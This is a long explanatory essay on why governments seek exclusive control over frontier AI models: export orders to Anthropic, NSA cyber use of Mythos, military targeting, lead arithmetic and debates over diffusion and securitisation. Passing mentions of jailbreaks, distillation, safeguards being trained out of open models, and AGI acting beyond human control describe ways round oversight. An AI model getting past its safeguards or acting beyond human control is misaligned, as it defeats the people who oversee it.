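# Why governments seek exclusive control over frontier AI

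## What does it mean for a state to seek a monopoly over AI?

A state seeks a monopoly over artificial intelligence when it tries to keep for itself all or nearly all of the power to decide who may possess, use, study or release the most capable AI models. It need not own them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny two models to all foreign nationals, though the government had not bought or seized anything. Anthropic then shut the models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

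Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The companies that train them, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Because the definition is relative, any list of controlled models goes out of date as soon as someone trains a better one.

### Weights, hosted access and open weights

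A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts them based on examples. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the plan for combining those numbers, together make up the complete working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). Copying the trained model costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

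Most users have hosted access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. They send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which send back answers. Other companies' software can send requests the same way, and some providers let customers train a model further for their own purposes without giving them the weights. The provider can log what people ask, refuse some requests, close an account or switch the model off.

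Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. (Developers often call such models "open source", though they usually keep the training data and code to themselves.) Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one. A developer can therefore open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing open-weight risk. Many standard safety procedures assume that the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it, and none of these is possible after an open release.

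A government's power to restrict a model depends on how people access it. An order to one company can cut off every user of a hosted model overnight. Once the weights are public, there is nobody left to order, so a state that wants to restrict the model has to act before publication. Andrew Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions for this reason. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes a different legal problem with hosted models: export law developed around things that move between countries, but the weights stay on American servers and only their use crosses the border.

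The largest open-weight models still take a great deal of computing power and skill to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the main danger of misuse to come from well-resourced actors. States are such actors, so an open release helps a rival government more than it helps a lone criminal. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported a finding by the British government's AI testing institute that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that figure holds, a state that controlled every closed model in the world would be only months ahead in cyber capabilities of what anybody can download.

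### Why a model is more like electricity than like a torpedo

A strategic enabler is a technology that raises a state's power across many activities at once. Electricity is an example, because it lights hospitals, drives factories and powers radar, and a country with plenty of it can make more of nearly everything, including torpedoes. By contrast, a torpedo only sinks ships. A navy gives up very little by keeping its design secret, because no hospital or factory needs one.

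Frontier models fit the description well. Reddie observes that one model can serve scientific research, software development, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning at the same time, for thousands or millions of users. That breadth gives almost every part of a government a reason to want the best model. It also makes exclusive control damaging, because a state that reserves an enabler for itself denies it to its own companies and universities. A country that reserved electricity for its army, for example, would have lacked the industry to equip that army.

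The comparison with electricity fails in one respect, however, because a frontier model is a file. When its developer keeps it closed, that file is stored in a small number of well-guarded data centres. The model is used much like a public utility but stored like a weapon, so a monopoly over it is at least conceivable in a way that a monopoly over electricity never was.

### The American agencies

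Because frontier AI has so many uses, several parts of the US government are involved in it, and they want different things from it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export rules and can require a company to get a licence before sending a product, software or technical information abroad. The department also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models, under voluntary agreements with their developers, for dangers such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, was pressed on whether it had analysed Anthropic's models itself before the June order, and he replied that assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global reported.

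CAISI has a heavy workload for a small office. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently brought CAISI closer, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has kept its basic task but has a new name, which is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

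The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) is interested in AI as a customer. Under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, military and intelligence agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon and gathers signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and breaking into electronic systems. Much of that work involves ciphers, which are methods of scrambling a message so that outsiders cannot read it. The key is the secret value, usually a long number, that unscrambles the message. A good cipher protects a message even from someone who knows the method but lacks the key. The NSA also looks for zero-days, which are flaws in software or hardware that the supplier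 does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. The agency can secretly exploit a flaw it finds or report it for repair, and it has reasons to do both because it attacks foreign networks and defends American government ones.

Models that find such flaws on their own are directly relevant to this work, and the NSA now has a formal role in judging them. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tasks the agency's director with deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

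### Five things a state may try to monopolise

A state may try to control five things: possession of a model's weights, the decision to release the model, its use, knowledge of how to build it, and the inputs needed to build it. Talk of "nationalising" AI obscures most of these distinctions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* proposes asking instead who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the last word. The first three questions correspond to possession, release and use, and a state can claim the last word over any of the five.

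A state can seek to control who may possess a model's weights. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have put model weights under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

Control of use means deciding who may run a model and for what. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its model Claude, which would have meant dropping the company's bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This account comes from *Who Governs the Machine?* by Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon wanted freedom for its own use, but a state can also try to deny use to others, as the June order did.

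Knowledge of how to build a frontier model is harder to contain, because people carry it in their heads. American law tries to restrict it by treating the disclosure of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Knowledge can also leak through ordinary use of a model. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which transfers some of the first model's abilities without any theft of weights. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

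A state may also want to decide whether and when developers release a model. Order 14409 is a modest step towards this. It invites developers to show a covered model to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners see it, and to choose those partners together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing for model releases.

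A state can also seek control over the inputs to AI, chiefly chips, electric power and skilled staff. Biden's rescinded rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that American firms could sell to particular countries. The Cairo Review describes a possible later stage of state involvement in which favoured projects get priority access to both hardware and energy. NSPM-11 sets up a reserve of outside experts for national security work, but this is far short of a monopoly because it does not stop anyone else from hiring them.

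A government can achieve one of these without achieving the others. A spy who steals a model's weights cannot run the model without chips. A government that can veto every release in San Francisco cannot control what a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes, and a country cut off from the best chips may still have engineers who can train a good model on worse ones.

### Rules for everyone and orders to one company

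Governments routinely restrict technology without monopolising it. The Associated Press report on CAISI uses the example of cars, for which federal researchers run crash tests, publish the results and set national safety standards. Any manufacturer can read the standards and sell cars that meet them, and the public can drive those cars.

The June order, by contrast, was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to one named company that it now needs a licence. The public could not read its terms until Bloomberg published the text four days later. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Two weeks later, a second letter restored access to one of the models for a list of "trusted partners", so officials were now choosing its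 users by name. Anthropic accepted in principle that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) asked for an open process, set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in predictable rules, but there is a real difference between blocking unsafe models through such a process and blocking them at officials' discretion.

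The line between regulation and monopoly is not always clear. Order 14409 appeared in full in the official gazette and is open to any developer, which makes it look like regulation. Yet its central threshold is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August. A published licensing law could also produce a monopoly, if officials granted licences only to a favoured few. And a secret order to a single firm may aim only to stop an imminent harm. Secrecy and singling out firms are therefore only warning signs. The better test is whether the state and its chosen partners end up with a capability that they deny to everyone else.

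### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

A state's shareholdings in AI companies are a poor measure of its control over AI. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its equity, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Kalash wants any such stake in an AI company to be passive, held by a separate public fund with little or no vote and no say over what models produce. A government with shares of that kind would collect returns but make none of the company's decisions. Ownership could even weaken the state's control, since Kalash worries that a state with money in an AI company will be slower to investigate it or enforce competition law against it.

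Governments more often control AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review expects American laboratories to stay private while the government's authority over them grows, a pattern often called soft nationalisation. It describes Beijing as having enough other ways to steer its developers that it does not need to seize them. But governments also depend on the companies. The US military and intelligence agencies rely on AI systems that private companies designed and own, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the United States could neither replicate this technology nor easily stop using it. A government can force a company to switch off a model, but getting the company to build the next one requires its engineers, its data centres and some willingness to cooperate.

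## Why do states expect advanced AI to give them an advantage?

Governments tolerate this dependence on private companies because they expect frontier models to make them stronger. They expect the models to help them break into other countries' computers, analyse intelligence and plan military operations faster, raise economic output, and speed up AI research itself. American agencies reportedly already use Anthropic's models for intelligence work and in war, though much of the public information about this comes from anonymous sources.

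### Cyber operations

To break into a foreign network, an intelligence agency has to find a flaw in software the target uses, write a program that exploits it, get the program inside, and move from machine to machine undetected. This takes skilled people, who are scarce, and much of their work is wasted once the supplier fixes the flaw. A model that can do some of this work eases the shortage, because an agency with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described an extreme case to US senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), asking what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones.

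The best-known real case is the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), Anthropic says the model can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company at first gave it to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* reported in April 2026, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA was one of them. Anthropic declined to comment, the NSA did not respond, and Axios could not establish what the agency did with the model. Most other organisations with access were using it defensively, to search their own systems for flaws.

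In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to the summary by Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, goes beyond their statement, which doesn't establish that the NSA has used the model this way. Curry writes that it is unclear whether Mythos plays any part in live operations.

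Only the British have spoken openly. Axios notes that the NSA's counterparts in the United Kingdom have said they have access to Mythos through their government's AI Security Institute. On the American side, the timing may be the most telling detail, because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a danger to its supply chain. If the reports are right, officials wanted the model badly enough to make an exception.

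### Intelligence analysis and military planning

Satellites, drones and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can read. A model can translate it, summarise it and pick out the parts that matter, which shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it. In war, the advantage depends on being faster than the enemy, because a commander gains by deciding before the other side has moved its launchers or repaired its radar.

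The US military's main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines classified data from many sources and helps officers find and prioritize targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in early 2026, ten times what was possible before the system.

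Officials have confirmed that they used AI in the war, but the accounts of Claude's part in it come from unnamed sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a March video that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify any system. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that his teams used AI every day and that humans were always in the loop, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A Washington Post report excerpted by the security site OODA Loop attributed its account of Maven's role in choosing targets to three people familiar with the system. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for the claim that Claude was used against Iran, and adds that the Pentagon had not explained how it used the model.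 *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also treats Claude's role as reported rather than established.

Even if all of this is accurate, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of the speed came from a frontier model. The tenfold figure compares operations with and without Project Maven, which began nearly a decade ago, long before Claude existed. Striking 1,000 targets also takes aircraft and missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that the speed has a drawback, since officers who review targets at this pace may rely too much on the system's suggestions.

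### Economic productivity

A state's military strength depends in the long run on its economy, which pays for weapons and supplies the factories and engineers to make them. If AI models take over part of the work in offices, laboratories and software companies, each worker produces more, and the state has more to tax and spend. This advantage takes longer to gain than one from hacking, but it is much broader. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and societies as well as armed forces.

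The most striking figures so far come from AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Software is also a favourable case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically, but cautioned that other kinds of work might not have seen the same acceleration. A large gain at a software company is therefore weak evidence of a large gain for a country, where most people do other kinds of work.

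### AI that speeds up AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, launching experiments, watching training runs and working out what went wrong. If models do more of this work, the next model arrives sooner and may be better at it. Researchers call the extreme form of this loop recursive self-improvement. A state could use a lead in AI for hacking, military planning and raising productivity. Faster AI research could also lengthen the lead, which is why the greatest hopes and fears depend on it.

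### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the outcome behind those hopes and fears a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project or state to dominate the whole world. He argues that whether the leader gains one depends on how its lead over the runner-up compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, spy and catch up, and several powers are likely to get there at about the same time.

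Mitre's testimony draws on a paper that he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd in February 2025. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or better ability across a wide range of mental tasks, and it sets out five problems that AGI would pose for national security:

- AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
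- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing whether it pays to hide forces or to hunt for them, or whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones.
- It might guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own in the world, beyond human control.
- The race to build it might make countries less secure and even start a war.

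The wonder weapon comes closest to Bostrom's idea, but to be decisive it would have to disable much more than a rival's cyber forces, because the rival would otherwise keep its missiles and submarines. The gradual shift in the balance of power needs no such breakthrough and better fits the reported uses of AI in Iran.

States may act on these possibilities even if they are unlikely. Mitre told the senators that what countries believe about AGI, including whether it gives an advantage to whoever develops it first, could become as critical as the technology itself. A government that thinks its rival is a year from a wonder weapon has a reason to race or to attack early, even if the weapon is impossible.

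### What a six-month lead is worth

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. (The clock measures the human's time, and a model usually finishes several times faster.)

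Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to about 1.67 doublings, which makes the leader's horizon about 3.2 times as long as its rival's. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, so a rival six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. With a one-year lead, the leader's horizon would be about ten times as long.

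The time horizon describes how hard a task can be before the model fails half the time, so a lead of 3.2 times doesn't mean that the leading state is 3.2 times as powerful or that its models do 3.2 times as much work. On easier tasks, both countries' models usually succeed and the lead is worth little. Suppose that breaking into a certain network would take a skilled person 20 hours. The leader's model would succeed more often than not, and the rival's would usually fail. If the job takes one hour, both sides can probably do it. The same lead can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the difficulty of the task and the consequences of failure. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a model that fails half the time, but nobody would use one to run a power station.

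The tests also cover only a small part of what states do. They consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR says models do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its human testers had little background on the tasks, like new employees, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

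Finally, a state has to put the model to use. It needs chips to run enough copies, staff who trust the results and know when not to, and, in wartime, the weapons to act on those results. A country whose models are six months behind the leader's could well get more out of AI if it has twice as many chips and uses them in every ministry.

### Is it better to invent a technology or to spread it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, builds on that last possibility in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which makes the main argument against racing for the best model. Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is the one that spreads it most widely, even if someone else invented it. Many scholars have held instead that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing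 industries, where it invents first and collects the profits before others catch up. Ding argues that this misses how the most important technologies work, because each industry has to redesign its machines, methods and training before it gains much, and that takes decades.

Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise more to the spread of machinery through many trades, helped by a large supply of practical mechanics, than to its cotton industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across much of manufacturing, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan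 took a strong lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so to the broader American use of computers and the larger supply of people trained to work with them.

The common factor is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, training and shared standards that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. His argument implies that a government should worry less about who currently has the best AI model and more about whether hospitals, manufacturers and local authorities can use a good one. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre similarly told the senators that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more in military history than making the breakthrough first.

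Three cases are a small sample, and the last one separates invention from adoption less cleanly than the others because Americans also invented much of modern computing. Ding's theory is also about economic power over decades, so it does not rule out a sudden military capability of the kind Mitre calls a wonder weapon. Still, it seriously weakens the idea that a few months' lead in models will by itself decide which country is strongest.

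### Could a lead compound?

The strongest reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own development by doing research. If AI models do AI research, a state's lead can start growing once the technology has spread through the AI laboratories, without waiting for hospitals and factories to change. Suppose, in the arithmetic above, that AI assistance cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8. A rival following the same path six months behind would fall from about a third of the leader's task length to about a tenth, even though it was still only six months behind.

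The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal test scores, computing data and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to the company's use of AI in research, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most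 of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

More detailed figures from OpenAI support both sides. Its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans remain a core part of the research. In September, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, but that figure measures effort rather than results.

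Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that models can complete, with 80 percent reliability, real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from general capability scores to METR's scale gives times 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how people measure human time, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but Naam argues that this is too small to explain all of it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

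There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but not enough to say that the speed-up will keep growing. Even a growing speed-up would not automatically favour one state. A rival laboratory that can use the leader's best model for its own research gets much of the same help, so the lead compounds only to the extent that the leader keeps that help to itself.

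## Why does the wish for advantage become a wish for exclusive control?

A government that wants the benefits of frontier AI could buy access to the best models and let everyone else do the same. It needs further reasons to want exclusive control. Some capabilities lose value once a rival has them too. Armies dislike suppliers that can cut them off, intelligence agencies hide their methods, states guard their monopoly on force, and officials fear blame for disasters. AI developers have also given governments a reason by describing their own models as too dangerous to release. Most of these reasons, taken alone, justify less than exclusive control.

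### Capabilities that lose value when rivals share them

A better cancer test is worth just as much to American patients if Chinese hospitals use it as well. But a model that finds zero-days is worth less to a state if a rival has it too. The rival can use it to find and repair the flaws in its own networks that the state could have exploited, and can also use it to attack the state. A state with such a capability therefore has a reason to stop others from getting it.

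Frontier models do both kinds of work, so restricting one always costs something. A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that openly releasing an AI model brings a country 10 units of benefit a year through its companies, hospitals and universities. If the government restricts it to a few approved users, that benefit falls to 4 units. In return, the government gains 8 units multiplied by *f*, the fraction of the year in which rivals lack the capability. Restriction wins when

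4 + 8*f* > 10, which means *f* > 0.75.

For restriction to beat open release, the lead has to last more than nine months. That threshold is the civilian benefit lost (6 units) divided by the value of a full year without rivals (8 units), or three-quarters of a year. If rivals catch up after six months, restriction yields 8 units, less than an open release would. If a full year without rivals were worth less than 6 units, restriction could never be the better choice.

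British government testers estimate that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. With that lead, restriction would yield between about 6.7 and 8.7 units, less than openness would. But the calculation covers only one capability for one year. A country whose developers keep producing better models can stay ahead indefinitely, even if rivals match each model within months. However, restriction also cuts the sales that pay for the next model. The calculation also leaves out misuse. If criminals with an openly released model did 2 units of damage a year, the lead at which restriction breaks even would fall from nine months to six.

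### Armies that depend on a supplier

The Cairo Review argues that once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. A company that forbids certain uses of its model can in effect veto some military plans, and commanders do not want to discover which ones in wartime. They also worry about having enough computing power. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing resources in a national emergency (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

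Assured access does not require exclusive access. An army can reserve fuel for wartime without stopping anyone from buying petrol in peacetime. It can also protect itself by using several suppliers, as the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 requires, which works only if there is a competitive private industry. Dependence leads to exclusion mainly when computing power runs short, because a chip running a military model cannot serve a hospital at the same time.

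### Secrecy about methods

When an intelligence agency reveals what its tools can do, it helps its targets defend themselves. The NSA therefore has good reason to hide how it uses AI models and some of the tests it judges them by. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether officials are restricting the right models, or doing so for the right reasons.

Governments can get access to AI models under published rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. Openness is easier for the AI Office because it has no hacking operations to protect, but a government can protect such operations and still publish the rules on who may use a model. The American testing framework was still unpublished in October 2026. In *The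 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) wrote that the unknowns included which models the framework covered and whether it barred sharing them with foreign governments.

### The state's monopoly on force

Early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who could challenge them, and later ones absorbed tanks, missiles and surveillance technology. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to absorb frontier AI too. Models that can attack critical infrastructure put a kind of force in private hands, and Leicht argues that open-weight models will eventually make it available to everyone. On this view, governments will act even without a particular rival in mind, because they are defending their own authority.

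Governments have not always gained exclusive control of powerful technologies. Leicht lists supercomputers among the technologies that states absorbed, but universities and oil companies have long run their own. Leicht also says that the printing press escaped control because no political structure was strong enough to stop its spread, and that cryptography escaped because it was too hard to contain. Leicht thinks AI will be easier to control because it depends on large data centres, heavy investment and the government's goodwill. If so, the desire for control may be old and general, but whether governments achieve it depends on the technology.

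### Blame for disasters and for lost benefits

An official who permits a release will be named in an inquiry if criminals use the model to shut down a power grid, but if the official blocks a model that would have helped to cure a disease, the patients never find out. This asymmetry favours restriction even when the expected benefits of release are larger. In the illustrative model, an official who gives civilian benefits half their weight compares 5 units with 2 + 8*f*, and prefers restriction after four and a half months instead of nine.

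Leicht describes meetings in which officials ask whether someone will find a jailbreak, meaning a way round the model's safeguards, copy its abilities through distillation, or steal it from a poorly guarded data centre. Companies can honestly answer only that such things are unlikely or would take time, but an intelligence official wants a firmer answer. According to Leicht, the administration accepted the release of Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, only after long negotiations over the filters that block dangerous requests. Developers of open-weight models cannot offer comparable assurance, because users can train the safeguards out.

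Fear of blame can also discourage restriction. A president who expects voters to punish the loss of a technological lead, or of jobs, has reason to fear a restriction more than an accident.

### Developers who call their own models dangerous

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that the company thereby conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to release like ordinary products. Once a company accepts that somebody must decide who gets the model, a government can ask why a private firm should make that decision.

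Anthropic has since gone further, proposing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while warning against overly broad powers. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

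But a developer's warning does not by itself lead a government to take control. RUSI recalls that in 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared that people would use such models for propaganda. No government took control then, but by 2026 the models could do things that intelligence agencies wanted for themselves. Asking for regulation is also different from asking for a state monopoly, since a law could let the state block dangerous models and leave the rest to the market. And governments can decline to regulate even when developers ask. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and the other leading laboratories also called for limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei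 called for oversight in a September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford.

### What securitisation theory adds

All these reasons assume that a threat exists and that governments respond to it. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat, a process they call securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the nation, and calls for measures outside the normal rules. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The danger may or may not be real, and its size does not determine whether the attempt succeeds. For example, governments take emergency powers to deal with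 terrorism but not road accidents, even though road accidents kill far more people.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic fits this pattern. RUSI writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it by citing technologies essential to national security, after a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The most important audience for that argument was a single company, which complied. Congress and the public had no chance to accept or reject it beforehand. RUSI grants that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a small group now decides who may use the models, on terms that others cannot see.

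Real threats alone can explain why governments worry about models that can hack, but they explain less well why governments choose such different remedies. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for the reason by measuring which words tend to occur close together in official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The word most closely tied to safety was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as part of the country's social infrastructure. Word patterns show how officials write, which may differ from what they do, and the American texts included a Biden order that President Trump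 has since rescinded. Still, the study counts against the idea that a sense of threat leads every state to the same kind of control.

Security arguments can even work against control. If the danger is that China gets ahead, any rule that slows an American laboratory seems to add to that danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates a nearly irresistible case against meaningful regulation, and describes how companies have adopted security arguments for this purpose. Amazon, for example, told the administration that open markets served the country's security as well as its economy.

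### The motives against control

The Action Plan of July 2025 shows how strong the motives against exclusive control were. It told agencies to remove regulations that hinder AI and said that whether to release a model openly was fundamentally the developer's decision. It supported open-weight models because they could become global standards built on American values. It also treated AI as an export industry and called a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would drive countries to America's rivals. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) noted that the plan's emphasis on speed could only help the industry lobby against regulation.

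Foreign customers want a reliable supplier, and a government that suddenly cuts them off damages their trust. The Cairo Review predicts that such cutoffs will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, since Washington cannot switch them off. The Action Plan did not resolve the conflict between promoting exports and restricting access. Its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists exporting American AI and stricter enforcement of chip export controls under the same heading.

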